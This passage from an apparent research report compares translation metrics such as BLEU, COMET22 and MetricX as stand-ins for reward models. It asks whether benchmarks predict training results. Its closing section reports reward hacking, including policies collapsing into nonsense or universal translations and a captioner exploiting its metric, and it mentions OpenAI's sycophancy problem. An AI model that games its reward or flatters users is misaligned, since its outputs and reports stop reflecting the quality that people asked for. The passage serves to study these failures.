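| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.756 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |

GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking translation systems but worse than BLEU at comparing translations of the same passage. A reward model has to compare outputs for the same input, so a developer who chose a scorer by how well it ranks systems could easily choose a bad one. COMET22 matched BLEU once the organisers removed the systems that had probably been tuned to metrics, which is a clear case of metric interference. The organisers also suspect that the harder texts, longer passages and wider range of languages affected the results.

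### Why BLEU stayed in use

Yearly testing did not make researchers abandon BLEU, a weak metric. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 769 papers and documented how researchers kept relying on BLEU long after better metrics existed. The organisers of the 2022 WMT test put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their results. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues were still encouraging researchers to move away from metrics that match words.

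In the 2025 data, one system had to lead another by 3.0 BLEU points before there was an 80% chance that people would also see a significant difference. Yet researchers have commonly treated a lead of half a point as a real improvement.

One benefit of BLEU's continued use is that it can serve as a check on the metrics that developers train translation systems on. Few developers now train on BLEU itself, so their systems have had little opportunity to exploit it. The check is limited because BLEU depends on the reference translations. In language pairs with poor references, BLEU's agreement with human judgments of systems was 0.15 lower than in pairs with excellent references, while COMET22's was only 0.04 lower.

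Some developers respond to the yearly results. *North Small Translate* (2026) cites the 2025 findings as a reason for replacing xCOMET and MetricX with GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. The yearly human ratings can also benefit private scorers. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports testing its developers' own scorer, TransRubric, on the ratings from the 2026 round.

### Whether benchmarks predict training results

The nearest equivalents for reward models are benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench, which are fixed collections of prompts and responses. Developers release new benchmarks from time to time, but each contains only responses from models that were available when it was built. Public leaderboards also don't cover reward models that companies keep private.

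Wen and colleagues' experiment with ten reward models showed that a reward model's benchmark accuracy partly predicts the results of training with it. Chang and colleagues found a weaker link when they varied the references instead of the scorer. Across five sources of references, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with users and the trained model's benchmark results was 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few points. A policy trained with references from a small Llama model did almost as well as one trained with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

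One reason for the gap is that benchmarks usually check only which of two responses gets the higher score, while training also depends on how much higher it is. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can therefore get the same benchmark result and still produce different policies.

Optimisation also soon leaves only good candidates to choose from, and these are harder to tell apart. *In the Blind* (2026) measured this with the WMT25 translations. When it considered only the translation that people had rated highest for each paragraph, the correlation with human ratings was still 0.495 for MetricX, but 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. All three metrics picked the better of two translations only 56% to 58% of the time.

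The WMT test comes closer to training conditions because some of the systems it evaluates have been optimised against the metrics. This is a side effect of how companies now build translation systems. A yearly test for reward models could do it deliberately, by optimising policies against each submitted reward model and having people rate the outputs. The audit-set theorem implies that a fixed benchmark cannot replace this step when the aim is to judge a patch.

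### Exploits that reach print

Optimising a score goes wrong less often than the published record suggests, because a captioner that ends half its sentences with "with a" makes a more interesting paper than a system that improves as intended. Developers routinely tuned statistical translation systems to BLEU for years, and most of that work never appeared in the literature on exploits.

Other pressures instead make failures seem less common. Researchers who propose a patch want to show that it works, and few of them look for new exploits elsewhere. Most metric designers never trained a system on their metrics, so exploits could go unnoticed. Companies have little reason to announce a failure they caught before release. OpenAI described its sycophancy and goblin problems after users had noticed them. Surprising results are also easier to publish, which favours a surprising success like *BLEUBERI*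 as much as a collapse.

Studies that train on several scores and report every result are less vulnerable to this selection. Wang and colleagues trained storytelling models on four metrics, and two of the runs produced nonsense. Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German system on six metrics or versions of metrics, and two of those runs collapsed into universal translations. Ten runs with four failures are too few to estimate a general rate, and the researchers may have chosen settings where they expected trouble. Still, complete collapse was neither rare nor inevitable in these runs, even without a patch. Milder exploits, such as wrong numbers or invented objects, are harder to count because researchers find them only when they look for them.
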